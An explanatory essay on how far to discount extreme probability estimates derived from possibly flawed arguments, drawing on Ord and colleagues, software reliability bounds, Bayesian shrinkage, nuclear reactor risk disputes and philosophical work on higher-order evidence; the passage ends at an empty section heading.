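# How far to discount confident probability estimates that rest on abstract arguments

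## Why an argument's probability is not the probability of the event

Physicists, engineers and forecasters sometimes have to estimate the probability of an event that has happened rarely or never. Without enough past cases to count, they use a scientific theory to build a model of the situation and calculate a probability from it. Some of these probabilities are extremely close to zero or one. A calculated probability holds only if the theory, the model and the calculation are all sound. People who must act on it want the probability of the event itself, which can differ from an extreme calculated value by a factor of thousands or millions.

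Suppose a team of experts examines a possible catastrophe and puts its probability at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg argue in *Probing the Improbable* (2008; published in the *Journal of Risk Research* in 2010) that it would be naive to adopt that figure directly. The experts are fallible. Among a billion arguments that all look watertight, many will have hidden flaws, so the chance that this one does is probably far greater than one in a billion.

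Write X for the event and A for the proposition that the argument is sound. Four quantities then need names:

- The **internal probability**, P(X|A), is the probability that the argument gives for the event, assuming the argument is sound. It is the figure in the experts' report.
- The **chance of argument failure**, P(not-A), is the probability that the argument has a flaw serious enough to void its number. A misprint in a footnote does not count.
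- The **fallback probability**, P(X|not-A), is the probability of the event if the argument turns out to be flawed.
- The **overall probability**, P(X), is what one should believe after allowing for the chance that the argument is wrong.

The overall probability is the internal probability, weighted by the chance that the argument is sound, plus the fallback probability, weighted by the chance that it is not:

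P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not-A)P(not-A)

This formula follows from the axioms of probability, so disagreements are about the numbers that go into it. Ord and colleagues suppose that the report looks very solid, with a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw. They also suppose that the catastrophe is unlikely even if the argument is flawed, and put its probability in that case at one in a thousand. The first term, the chance that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens anyway, is then just under one in a billion. The second term, the chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens, is one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the experts' figure of one in a billion, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the argument had been flawed.

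The same problem applies to an argument that the catastrophe is impossible. Such an argument sets P(X|A) to zero, which removes the first term but leaves the second unchanged. The experts also cannot solve the problem by including the chance of error in their own calculation. They can allow for a mistake in one part of it, for instance by proving the same point in two ways, but the enlarged argument may also be flawed, and only a further argument could allow for that.

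*Probing the Improbable* applies the formula to its own argument. If there is a 90% chance that the paper is wrong and that readers should take safety reports at face value, the overall probability is 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in ten million. That is still a hundred times the original figure. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same point for courts, which may hear figures such as a physicist's estimate, given in a talk, that the probability of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider was below 10^-40. When an argument gives a probability that small, the first term is negligible for practical purposes, and the overall probability depends on how likely the argument is to fail and how likely the disaster is if it does.

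### Which way a flaw moves the estimate

The same formula lowers estimates that are very high. In 2010 the essayist Scott Alexander imagined a forecasting website whose model gives an incumbent 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning an election, and a reader who knows nothing else about the race. The modeller may have misunderstood how people vote, a programmer may have left a bug in the code, or a staff member may have put the numbers beside the wrong candidates. Each of these surely happens more often than once in a billion forecasts. Without the model the reader would have said 50% (an actual incumbent in Congress would deserve more, around 90%), and if the model is worthless, the reader's estimate should still be 50%. If the model has one chance in a thousand of being worthless, the incumbent's overall probability is about 99.95%. This small drop for the incumbent raises the challenger's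 chance from one in a billion to about one in two thousand.

Call the move from the internal to the overall probability the **discount**, with the warning that it can raise a number as well as lower it. Rearranging the formula shows its size:

P(X) − P(X|A) = P(not-A) × [P(X|not-A) − P(X|A)]

The discount is the chance that the argument fails multiplied by the gap between the event's probability if the argument holds and its probability if the argument fails. It lowers the estimate when the first probability is larger and raises it when the second is larger.

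People often object that a flaw could as easily have made the estimate too high as too low. For example, a bug might have prevented the election program from reporting the incumbent's true chance of 999,999,999,999 in a trillion. Ord and colleagues accept this objection for estimates in general but not for extreme ones. An estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most a billionth but too low by almost 1, so practically any fallback estimate will be higher. For an estimate close to 1, practically any fallback estimate will be lower.

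Alexander's reply is more general. Evidence moves a person away from an initial opinion, and weak evidence moves them less. If the only source for the incumbent's 999,999,999 chances in a billion were someone who hallucinated an angel announcing it, nobody would accept the figure because the angel was equally likely to have erred in either direction. They would go back to 50%. On this account, a flaw in an argument moves the estimate toward whatever one would have believed without the argument. For a catastrophe that usually means upward, but not always. If other evidence put the event at one in a billion and a shaky argument then raised it to one in a thousand, doubt about the argument should lower the estimate again.

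Both replies establish the direction of the discount but not its size. If flawed arguments err symmetrically in orders of magnitude, as the objector claims, then when the stated probability is one in a billion, the true probability might be a thousand times lower for half of them and a thousand times higher for the other half. The average of the two is about one in two million, still well above the experts' figure. But with a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument fails, the overall probability is only 1.5 in a billion, which is hardly a correction worth making. The original example reached one in a million because it assumed that, if the argument fails, the catastrophe has a chance of one in a thousand, a million times the experts' figure. Choosing that number is much harder than the rest of the exercise.

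### When the discount is small or absent

A probability is not suspect merely because it is tiny. If a billion people each hold one lottery ticket, Bob's chance of winning is one in a billion, and Alexander argues that doubts about how the lottery works should not raise it. Someone may have rigged the draw, but there is no more reason to think they rigged it for Bob than for anyone else. The fallback is therefore also one in a billion, so there is no gap between the two estimates and no discount to apply. The experts' estimate for the catastrophe differs because they reached it through an argument, while one in a billion is the chance a person would give Bob before hearing any argument.

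The exemption covers only flaws that treat all players alike and still leave one winner. Alexander mentions a lottery commissioner who decides that everyone is a winner and splits the jackpot a billion ways. If that counts as winning and has more than one chance in a billion of happening, it accounts for most of Bob's probability of winning.

Critics of Ord and colleagues worried that their formula would forbid dropping a pencil, since no one can prove that doing so will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that when no plausible mechanism connects an act with a disaster, not doing the act seems just as likely to cause it, so the two risks cancel. This works for pencils, but it is less clear what counts as a plausible mechanism in a disputed case. Someone who thinks a feared catastrophe is as arbitrary as the pencil example will want a very low fallback probability for it.

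Allowing for a flaw in the argument hardly changes a moderate estimate, provided that a flaw is unlikely. In an example from Ord and colleagues, a small error term doubles an estimate of 0.001% to 0.002% but raises an estimate of 10% only to 10.001%. Under the formula, if an argument has one chance in a thousand of failing, an estimate of 10% must stay between 9.99% and 10.09%, however likely the event is if the argument fails. An estimate of one in a billion could rise to about one in a thousand.

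A moderate estimate can also change substantially if the argument behind it is unreliable. If an argument implies a 10% probability but has a 30% chance of failing, and the event's probability would be 50% if it failed, the overall probability is 22%. Abstract arguments about unfamiliar subjects may well be that unreliable, so moderate estimates based on them deserve as much scrutiny as extreme ones.

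The correction is usually tiny in absolute terms, so whether it is worth making also depends on the stakes. An extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths adds a thousand expected deaths, while the same extra chance of a house fire would not justify spending an afternoon on the correction.

### Theory, model and calculation

The chance that an argument fails is easier to judge in parts. Risk analysts commonly separate **parameter uncertainty**, doubt about the values put into a model, from **model uncertainty**, doubt about whether the model has the right structure. Ord and colleagues find this division too crude for their purpose because it leaves out arithmetic mistakes and errors in the science behind the model. They assess an argument's theory, model and calculations separately.

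Take the chance that a particular asteroid will hit the Earth. The theory is Newtonian mechanics or general relativity. The model applies the theory to these bodies, with their measured positions, velocities and masses, and with decisions about what to leave out: the asteroid's inner structure, perhaps, or the pull of the other planets. The calculation works out what the model implies. Theory and model need only be adequate, meaning that they predict the relevant features as precisely as the question requires. Newtonian mechanics is adequate for a great many purposes and hopeless for the orbitals of electrons. With T for an adequate theory, M for an adequate model and C for a correct calculation, the chance that the argument is sound is

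P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

If each of the three has one chance in a thousand of failing, the argument fails about three times in a thousand. The formula treats mistakes in calculation as independent of the other two, which is convenient but probably not quite true, since a team in a hurry may choose a poor model and also mistype an equation.

Calculation errors can be very simple. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because a piece of Lockheed Martin's software used Imperial units where NASA's software expected metric ones. Errors can also go unnoticed for years. A standard search routine in Java contained a bug that was discovered only after nine years because it affected only very large lists. The rate of such errors in published research is also far higher than one in a billion.

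Even much more careful work can rest on a flawed model. On March 1, 1954, the United States detonated a thermonuclear device at Bikini Island in the Castle Bravo test. Its designers predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons and got 15, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, and the fallout irradiated islanders, servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing trawler. The designers were experts who understood the nuclear physics and knew the stakes were high, but they had wrongly assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the fuel would react.

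A model can also produce an absurdly small probability with no mistake in the arithmetic. Political scientists have long asked how likely a single vote is to decide a US presidential election. One approach treats every voter as an independent toss of the same coin. According to the estimates collected by Dowding in *Is it Rational to Vote?*, the probability is 0.00006 if the coin is exactly fair, but about 10^-90 if it comes up for one candidate with probability 0.499. If the coin's probability is 0.505, the result is something like 10^-2,659. Gelman, King and Boscardin (1998), in *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred*, instead used a forecasting model fitted to past elections, polls and economic data, and got about one in ten million for a close election such as 1992.

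Toby Ord explains in *Casting the decisive vote* that, with so many independent tosses, the coin model puts nearly all the probability on a narrow range of vote shares around the assumed value. Setting that value slightly away from 50% therefore assumes that the election will be close but not tied, and the model's tiny probability of a tie follows from that assumption. If the value could lie anywhere from 40% to 60%, the probability rises back to roughly one in the number of voters. The coin model also fits real elections poorly. In 1985, control of the upper house in the Australian state of Victoria, with some 2.5 million voters, came down to a single vote.

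Someone who considered only parameter uncertainty might debate whether 0.499 or 0.505 was the better value and never notice that the mistake was treating the value as known. Gelman, King and Boscardin report that in space shuttle safety and DNA matching, too, estimates based on data had much better **calibration**, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur, than estimates from purely theoretical models. But good calibration on familiar cases does not guarantee good calibration on unfamiliar ones. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) gives the example of a neural network tuned to high accuracy on one body of data, which gives no reliable warning when its inputs come from a kind of data it was not trained on.

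Theories fail as well, though less often than models. Physicists once explained heat as a fluid called caloric, and chemists explained burning by a substance called phlogiston. Ord and colleagues add Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, which was more than a hundred times too low. Kelvin calculated how long the planet would have taken to cool, and they count his error as a failure of theory because he could not have allowed for the heat of radioactive decay, which no one had yet discovered. But his mistake was largely one of modelling. Adding the known radioactivity to his calculation does not correct the estimate. Allowing for convection in the Earth's interior corrects far more of the error, as Kelvin's contemporary John Perry showed in 1895, before anyone discovered radioactivity, in an analysis that later scientists neglected or forgot.

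## How large the discount should be in theory

The size of the discount depends heavily on the fallback probability, which is the chance of the event if the argument is flawed. There is rarely any record from which to estimate this probability. Engineers who assess safety equipment can avoid estimating it by assuming the worst case.

### Assuming the worst

In the early 1990s British regulators had to decide whether to license Sizewell B, a nuclear power station whose primary protection system ran on software. The system was originally required to fail no more than once in every 10,000 times the plant called on it. Nuclear industry experts could not agree that the evidence, including tests and code analysis, supported that figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then showed that one failure in 1,000 would be sufficient, partly because a stronger reliability claim could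 be made for a simpler hardware backup. The regulators accepted the software on that basis. Extensive testing after licensing supported the one in 1,000 figure with high confidence.

*Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes how people seemed to reason in these discussions. If they were reasonably confident of one in 10,000, they would claim only one in 1,000 to be safe, and then treat the weaker figure as true when they calculated the risk of the whole plant. Nobody had specified how confident they were, or how to account for the remaining doubt.

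Suppose an expert is willing to make a single statement about the system's unknown failure probability: with confidence 1 − x, it is at most y. Many different sets of beliefs fit that statement. The probability that the system fails the next time it is needed is the average of the possible failure probabilities, weighted by how much the expert believes in each. To find the worst case, push every portion of belief as high as the statement permits. The share 1 − x then sits exactly at y, and the share x sits at 1, where failure is certain. The average is

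y(1 − x) + 1 × x = x + y − xy

This is the basic formula with x as the chance of argument failure, y as the internal probability and a fallback probability of 1.

With 99% confidence in a failure probability of one in 100,000, the bound is 0.01 + 0.00001 − 0.0000001, or about one in 100. An engineer using the informal reasoning would have claimed one in 1,000 from the same 99% confidence. That claim requires 99.901% confidence in the figure of one in 100,000, or 99.91% if the figure is one in 10,000, as at Sizewell. Lowering the figure further hardly helps, because the bound can never be lower than the doubt x. Even if an argument concludes that the system cannot fail, an engineer must be 99.9% sure of the argument to claim one in 1,000.

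Bishop and colleagues consider this bound too conservative to be useful by itself. It assumes that if the expert is wrong, the system always fails, and a single success is enough to refute that. Suppose that the system has now worked n times without failing. The worst case still places the expert's belief at two points, y and some higher value z, but z can no longer be 1. It has to be high enough to raise the average and low enough that the system could plausibly have survived n uses. The bound becomes the largest value, over all choices of z, of

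[y(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + z(1 − z)ⁿx] / [(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + (1 − z)ⁿx]

If an expert starts out 99% confident that the chance of failure is at most one in 2,000, or 0.0005, the bound falls from 0.0105 to 0.0030 after one success, 0.00085 after ten and 0.00057 after fifty. It never falls below 0.0005, however long the system runs, because the worst case puts all of the expert's favourable belief exactly at that value. The bound can go lower if the expert gives some probability to the system having no faults at all. With the rest of the example unchanged, 1,000 successes bring the bound down to 0.00019 if that probability is 50%, and to 0.00003 if it is 90%. Bishop and colleagues think that experts would find this kind of judgment more natural. Someone can believe that the designers of a very simple system may have got it completely right, but it is hard to justify saying that a complex system with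 known imperfections almost never fails.

The fast improvement over the first fifty uses depends heavily on the expert's initial 99% confidence. The standard statistical calculation assumes no such confidence in advance, and requires 4,602 uses without failure to establish with 99% confidence that the probability of failure per use is at most one in 1,000. Both calculations assume that the tests resemble real use and that the testers notice every failure, and either assumption may be wrong. Protection systems can be tested repeatedly, but for a catastrophe that could happen only once there may be no comparable trials, which leaves only the original bound. Supporting a probability of one in a billion would then require at least 99.9999999% confidence in the argument.

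### Choosing the fallback probability

For most catastrophes a fallback probability of 1 is absurd. If physicists make a mistake in arguing that a particle collider is safe, the collider is still probably safe. A more realistic value could come from a **base rate**, the frequency of the event in a class of comparable cases. This works well for elections, because there are many past incumbents to count, but an unprecedented disaster has no past occurrences. If fifty comparable experiments had ended safely, Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary disaster and one imaginary success to the record, would give the next one a one in 52 chance of disaster. That number mostly reflects how few experiments there have been. Counting the natural collisions between cosmic rays and the Moon, many of them at higher energies, would give a minute probability, but only by assuming that those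 collisions are comparable to the collider's. That assumption is a central part of the physicists' safety argument, so it cannot be used to estimate the probability of disaster if the argument is wrong.

Scott Alexander proposed returning to whatever one believed before hearing the argument. This is reasonable if the earlier belief had an independent basis. But someone who assumed colliders were safe because physicists said so loses some of the support for that belief on learning that the physicists' argument has a flaw.

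The fallback can also come from the remaining arguments. Ord and colleagues praise a 2008 analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider for providing several. The first is that any black hole would evaporate almost immediately. If that is wrong, black holes would probably keep an electric charge, and those created by cosmic rays would then already have stopped inside the Earth and other bodies without harming them. If that is wrong too, black holes that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument provides a fallback for the one before it, but the probability to use if the last one fails must come from somewhere else.

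The choice of fallback greatly affects the overall probability. The table shows the overall probability under different fallbacks when a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion.

| Fallback probability | Overall probability if the report has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed | Overall probability if the report has a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 91 million |
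| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200 |

Making a flaw ten times as likely multiplies the answer by at most ten. Raising the fallback from one in a million to one half multiplies the answer in the middle column by about 250,000.

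The fallback is also usually the harder of the two to estimate. Researchers can check many published arguments and count how many had serious errors, but they can't estimate the fallback this way because it concerns one particular event and a flaw that nobody has found. It is an average over all the flaws the argument might have, and a rare kind can dominate that average. Suppose that 99 out of 100 serious flaws would leave the chance of catastrophe at one in 100 million, and that the remaining one would mean the scientists had misunderstood the physics and the chance was one in ten. The fallback is then about one in 1,000, almost all of it from the rare flaw. If the rare flaw made up one in 10,000 serious flaws instead of one in 100, the fallback would be about one in 100,000, and it is hard to see what evidence researchers could use to tell which share is right.

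One way around this is to work backwards from the decision. Ord and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from running the Large Hadron Collider. Destroying the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive, so the chance that the safety argument fails, multiplied by the fallback (the chance of disaster if it does fail), must be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the argument has a one in 10,000 chance of failing, which they consider generous to the physicists, the fallback must be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument. A critic could answer that finding a mistake in a safety report is no reason to give the end of the world a 0.15% chance. The calculation does not settle that disagreement, but it makes the question easier because people only have to judge whether the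 fallback is above or below 0.15%.

### Treating the estimate as a noisy measurement

So far an argument has been either sound or worthless. Many flawed estimates are merely inaccurate. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb were wrong by a factor of a little over two, and their prediction was still far better than no prediction. An estimate of this kind resembles a reading from an imprecise instrument, and Bayesian statistics has a standard way to combine such a reading with a prior, meaning what one would believe without it. For probabilities that may be wrong by factors of ten, it makes sense to work with their base-10 logarithms, so that one in 10,000 becomes −4 and one in a million becomes −6. If the errors follow a bell curve on that scale, the combined estimate is

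(prior/s₀² + report/s²) / (1/s₀² + 1/s²)

where s₀ is the typical error of the prior and s is the typical error of the report. Take a prior centred on one in 10,000 and a report of one in a million. If the two are equally reliable, the result is −5, or one in 100,000. If the report's typical error is twice as large as the prior's, the result is −4.4, about one in 25,000, and if it is half as large, the result is −5.6, about one in 400,000.

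These figures are midpoints, but the overall probability is the average of the possible values, which is higher. If the prior and the report are each typically off by a factor of ten, the true value could easily be five times above or below one in 100,000, and the higher values raise the average more than the lower ones reduce it. The average is about one in 27,000, so using the midpoint instead would understate the risk almost fourfold.

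The formula also assumes that errors on the logarithmic scale are equally likely in either direction. In *Combining Expert Opinion under a Psychophysical Law*, Janssens compared people's ratings of how severe various illnesses were with values drawn from court awards. The ratings rose roughly as the cube of the court values, and Janssens had to correct for this before averaging them. An analyst who knows that safety reports tend to err toward reassurance would have to correct for that too.

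Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a general case for this kind of shrinkage in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). One of his examples is a beer-ranking website that adds ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, all at the site's average of 3.66 stars. A beer with a single five-star review scores only 3.78, while a beer with a hundred of them scores 4.88. Karnofsky argued that donors should treat calculations of how much good a charity does in the same way, because a spectacular result from a rough calculation is more likely to reflect a bad calculation than a spectacular charity. He also admitted that the adjustment is much easier for beers, because the site's average rating is known. It is much less clear what the average is for charities, or whether a deworming programme should be compared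 with other deworming programmes, with health charities or with charities in general.

Nuclear engineers had already faced the same problem. The US government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 had estimated how often a reactor core would melt, and Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979), in *Expert Opinion and Statistical Evidence*, treated that estimate as one expert's opinion. Their prior came from 310 reactor-years of American experience without a core melt, with a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant counted as 0.03 of a melt. They then updated it with the study's estimate, taking published criticism into account. The study's most likely value was 1.5 melts per 100,000 reactor-years, which they judged was probably ten times too low. Yet the most likely value after the update was 1.8 per 100,000, close to the study's own. Norman Rasmussen, the study's director, cited their analysis in testimony to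 Congress.

Easterling explained what had happened in *Comments on the Bayesian Method for Estimating Reactor Core Melt Frequency* (1980). The opinion of the study and its critics was equivalent to observing one core melt in 6,667 reactor-years. The prior, which Apostolakis and Mosleh had thought cautious, was equivalent to observing −0.88 core melts in 120 reactor-years, and this impossible observation cancelled most of the one melt. In their *Reply to "Comments on the Bayesian Method"* (1980), Apostolakis and Mosleh conceded that the prior had given too much weight to very low frequencies. They also pointed out that their critics' version of the calculation raised the most likely value almost eightfold but changed their other results much less. The average, which is what matters for the overall probability, rose only from 1.7 to 2.9 melts per 10,000 reactor-years.

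Another critic, Martz (1979), in *On the Correct Use of the Bayesian Method*, objected that Apostolakis and Mosleh had the method backwards and should have used the study as the prior and the operating record as the data. Bayes' theorem permits either order, as they replied, and the judgments that go into it matter more than the order. Lewis (1984), in *Bayesian Estimation of Core-Melt Probability*, did use the study as the prior and the absence of core melts as the data, which lowered the study's average frequency by a factor of two to four. Apostolakis and Mosleh, who had made an allowance for the critics, had raised it to almost twice the study's figure.

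Estimates may also need shrinking because of how people choose among them. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, imagine three options that are all worth exactly zero, each with an unbiased estimate whose typical error is one unit. The highest of the three estimates will be, on average, 0.85 units too high. With thirty options the expected disappointment is about two units, according to Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011). If the three options' true values are instead one unit apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 units. Smith and Winkler first reported 0.22 for this case, but their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) raised the figure after an error was found in their simulation. Calculated risks will likewise tend to be too low when a company compares many reactor designs and builds the one with the lowest calculated risk, or commissions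 several safety analyses and publishes the most reassuring.

Their remedy is to shrink every estimate toward a prior before comparing them. If there are many similar options, the spread of their estimates helps show how strong the prior should be. Coverage Critic's *The optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) objects that the remedy is often unrealistic for donors, who understand their uncertainty too poorly to express it in precise probabilities. The objection seems at least as strong for a single safety report about an unprecedented technology, because there are no similar reports to learn from.

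### Where the methods disagree

Shrinkage and the basic formula can give the same answer for one report and very different answers for another. With a prior of one in 10,000 and an equally reliable report of one in a million, shrinkage gave a midpoint of one in 100,000. The basic formula gives about the same result if the fallback is one in 10,000 and the report has a 9% chance of being worthless. If the report's figure were one in ten trillion instead, the basic formula would still give about one in 110,000, because its answer can't fall below 9% of the fallback. Shrinkage would give about one in 300 million. It assumes that the report is off by a factor of ten or so and assigns almost no probability to an error of a factor of a billion, which a failure of theory can produce. An analyst can fix this by assuming that more extreme reports have larger errors. If the typical error is as large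 as the distance between the report and the prior, nine factors of ten in this case, shrinkage gives about one in 13,000.

Karnofsky made that assumption when he considered people who claim, with almost no evidence, that an action would have enormous benefits. If the prior is centred on zero with a spread of one unit, and someone claims a benefit of X units with an error that is also about X, the expected benefit is X/(X² + 1). A claim of 10 units is then worth about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 units only about 0.001. Under the basic formula, by contrast, a claim with a 99.99% chance of being worthless still has an expected benefit of 0.0001 times X, which grows without limit as X grows. In the comments on his post, Karnofsky therefore criticised *Probing the Improbable* for its remark that its method would matter even if it had a 90% chance of being wrong. He thought that such an allowance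 looks modest but can give far too much credit to an extreme claim. Ord replied that the paper was consistent with Bayesian reasoning and that a bell curve, on an ordinary or a logarithmic scale, was the wrong prior for such cases.

Ord seems right on that point about safety reports, because a wrong unit or a missing reaction can make an estimate worthless in one step, while a bell curve suits errors that build up from many small ones. Karnofsky's warning still applies to the fallback, since anyone who picks a high one for a far-fetched disaster has already assumed most of the conclusion. The two methods can also be combined by first shrinking the report's estimate toward the prior to allow for ordinary inaccuracy, then applying the basic formula to allow for the chance that the report is worthless. This requires a prior, two error sizes, a chance of failure and a fallback, and the reactor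 dispute shows how easily experts can misjudge even one of these. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky's post, thought the adjustment was better for showing that a literal estimate was misleading than for calculating a precise replacement.

The worst-case bound is a useful first check because it requires only a claim and a degree of confidence in it. If the bound is low enough for the decision at hand, nobody needs to argue about the fallback. A bound that is too high is not yet evidence of danger, because most of it may come from assuming that disaster is certain if the argument is flawed.

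## Whether doubt about one's own reasoning should lower confidence

An estimate of the chance that an argument fails could itself be wrong. Hume argued in *Of scepticism with regard to reason* (1739) that following this doubt consistently would eliminate all belief. The rules of arithmetic are certain, but people make mistakes in applying them, so a merchant can trust a long sum only as far as experience with such sums allows. The merchant's judgment of his own reliability is also fallible, so it needs another judgment to correct it, and so on without end. Hume concluded that these corrections would eventually reduce the original confidence to nothing, however strong it was and however small each reduction.

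Under the basic formula, being unsure how much to trust an argument changes the overall probability only if it changes the average level of trust. Suppose an argument gives a claim a probability of 99%, someone has 95% trust in the argument, and the claim would have an even chance if the argument were worthless. The overall probability is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.5, or 96.55%. If the person then decides that the right level of trust could equally well be 91% or 99%, the average is still 95%, so the answer is still 96.55%. Doubts about those two figures, and doubts about those doubts, also matter only if they change the average.

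Hume assumed that every new doubt lowers confidence, but people can underrate their own reasoning, and reflection should then raise their confidence. Even an endless series of reductions can have a small total. If the first doubt removes 5% of the trust in the reasoning, the second removes 2.5% of what is left, and the percentage keeps halving, trust never falls below 90% and the claim's probability stays above 94%. If trust did fall to zero, the claim's probability would return to its fallback of 50%. Doubt could not reduce that probability to zero, because the same doubts apply to the claim's denial, and the two probabilities must add up to 100%.

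Hume did not believe the conclusion either, and doubted that anyone ever had. He thought that people can no more stop judging than stop breathing, and that the later steps of the argument were too strained to affect what anyone believes. People should still follow the first step and correct their judgments by their record in similar ones. Hume added that the correction depends on how simple or intricate the question is. People can stop correcting when they have no further information about their own reliability.

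### Evidence about the reasoner

Philosophers call information about how well someone is reasoning **higher-order evidence**. In *Higher-Order Evidence*, Christensen (2010) imagines an experiment with a drug that ruins people's ability to solve simple logic puzzles. Four out of five people are susceptible, and they feel normal but almost always get the wrong answer. A practice question asks a volunteer what must be true if all bulls are fierce and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull. The volunteer confidently concludes that Ferdinand is not a bull, but then learns from the experimenters that the coffee they served had contained the drug.

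The answer is correct, and it follows from the premises regardless of what was in the coffee. Christensen thinks the volunteer should still become much less confident, even if the volunteer is immune. Betting heavily on the answer would be unreasonable. If the puzzle had been about the dose for a critically ill patient, the volunteer would be wrong to write the prescription without asking someone else to check it.

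A stubborn volunteer might argue that because drugged people almost always get the puzzle wrong and her answer is right, the drug has not affected her. But people susceptible to the drug would find the same reasoning just as convincing. Christensen concludes that she must set aside, or "bracket", at least some of her original reasons for the answer. If she set them all aside, she would have only the facts about the drug to go on, and these put the chance that her answer is correct at a little over 20%.

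A friend who solved the same puzzle without the drug has no reason to lose confidence on learning that the volunteer's coffee was drugged. The same information can therefore require one person to discount an argument but not another. The author of a safety report is partly in the volunteer's position, because the author's trust in the report rests partly on the reasoning that may be flawed. A reader who has not followed that reasoning can treat the author's error rate as ordinary evidence, like the accuracy of a thermometer. A reader who checks the report must also allow for the chance of missing a flaw.

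### Matching confidence to reliability

Schoenfield (2015), in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*, discusses a pilot who calculates that there is enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Ground control then warns that lack of oxygen at this altitude impairs reasoning, and that pilots there get such calculations right only half the time. Many philosophers think the pilot's confidence should drop to 50%, and that it should be 60% if pilots were right 60% of the time. Schoenfield calls this view calibrationism. It requires people to judge their reliability independently of the reasoning in question, since otherwise the pilot could use the calculation itself as evidence that it was done correctly.

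The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes several rules that tie confidence to expected reliability. Roger White formulated, without endorsing it, the rule that confidence in a conclusion should equal one's prior expected reliability about it. Adam Elga's version says that people who find that an adviser disagrees should give themselves the chance of being right that they would have given before thinking the question through, had they known the circumstances. Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz defend a version in which expected reliability sets one's confidence in whatever the evidence actually supports.

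Expected reliability, in this sense, already includes the fallback, because it covers every way of being right, even a flawed argument that happens to reach a true conclusion. In the example with 95% trust, the conclusion's expected reliability is 96.55%. Discounting that figure again would count the same doubt twice.

Reliability also depends on the base rate. Suppose that one plant in 10,000 is dangerous and that an inspector classifies 99% of safe plants and 99% of dangerous plants correctly. If the inspector calls a plant safe, the chance that it is dangerous is about one in a million. If the inspector calls it dangerous, the chance that it is dangerous is only about 1%. Someone who put 99% confidence in the inspector's verdict would be far off in both cases.

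If only 60% of the opinions that someone holds with 80% confidence are true, that person has reason to trust such opinions less, whether or not the excess confidence was irrational. *Being Rational and Being Wrong* (Dorst, 2023) questions when such poor calibration shows that people are irrationally overconfident.

### Whether a correct argument keeps its force

Schoenfield's objection to calibrationism concerns which answer should receive the confidence that matches the reasoner's expected reliability. Suppose the pilot's expected reliability is 60%, and the pilot concludes that there is enough fuel when the gauges and charts show that there is not. If the 60% goes to the pilot's own conclusion, a belief that contradicts all the evidence about the fuel counts as rational. Schoenfield thinks this makes rationality too easy to achieve. For example, if someone with an excellent record of simple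 reasoning about coins saw a hundred heads in a row and concluded that the next toss would be tails, that record would make their confidence rational.

The alternative is to give the 60% to whatever the evidence supports. The pilot should then be 60% confident that there is too little fuel, despite having just calculated the opposite. Schoenfield considers this version unmotivated. It is also hard to use, since a pilot who could tell which answer the evidence supported would not have made the mistake.

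Lasonen-Aarnio (2013), in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, questions whether a warning that one's reasoning may be faulty should reduce confidence at all. A climber, for example, checks several times that a rope is securely anchored, then learns that the altitude may be impairing their judgment. The climber ought to believe what the evidence about the anchor supports, but apparently also ought to suspend judgment because of the warning. A higher rule might settle which requirement wins, but the climber could also get evidence of having misapplied that rule, and would then need another. If some final rule is immune to such doubts, it is unclear why the original rule could not have been. Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that a belief can remain rational even when the believer has what looks like strong evidence that it is not. Conee, in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment*,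 replies that some theories of higher-order evidence escape the main argument.

Horowitz points out an awkward consequence of keeping full confidence. A pilot who ignored every warning that altitude might be impairing their reasoning could count each conclusion as correct and infer from this excellent record that altitude had never been a problem. In later work, Lasonen-Aarnio accepts that such a pilot shows a bad disposition that will often lead to mistakes, even if this particular belief fits the evidence.

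Schoenfield's later work offers a way to reconcile the two sides by distinguishing the best plan to follow from the best plan to make. Someone who needs to leave the house at 10:30 but always runs late should plan to leave at 10. Likewise, believing whatever a correct argument supports is an excellent plan for people who would carry it out perfectly, but real people will also believe what an argument supports when it only seems correct. If a hundred people took Christensen's drug and all kept their confidence, about eighty would be confidently wrong.

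The best plan to make is what matters when deciding how far to trust a stated probability, and it favours the discount. Lasonen-Aarnio's view still has a practical lesson. The warning to the climber did not loosen the anchor or weaken the reasons for trusting it, so the climber should ask someone at a lower altitude to check the reasoning. Finding no error would restore much of the lost confidence.

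### Whether doubt needs a reason

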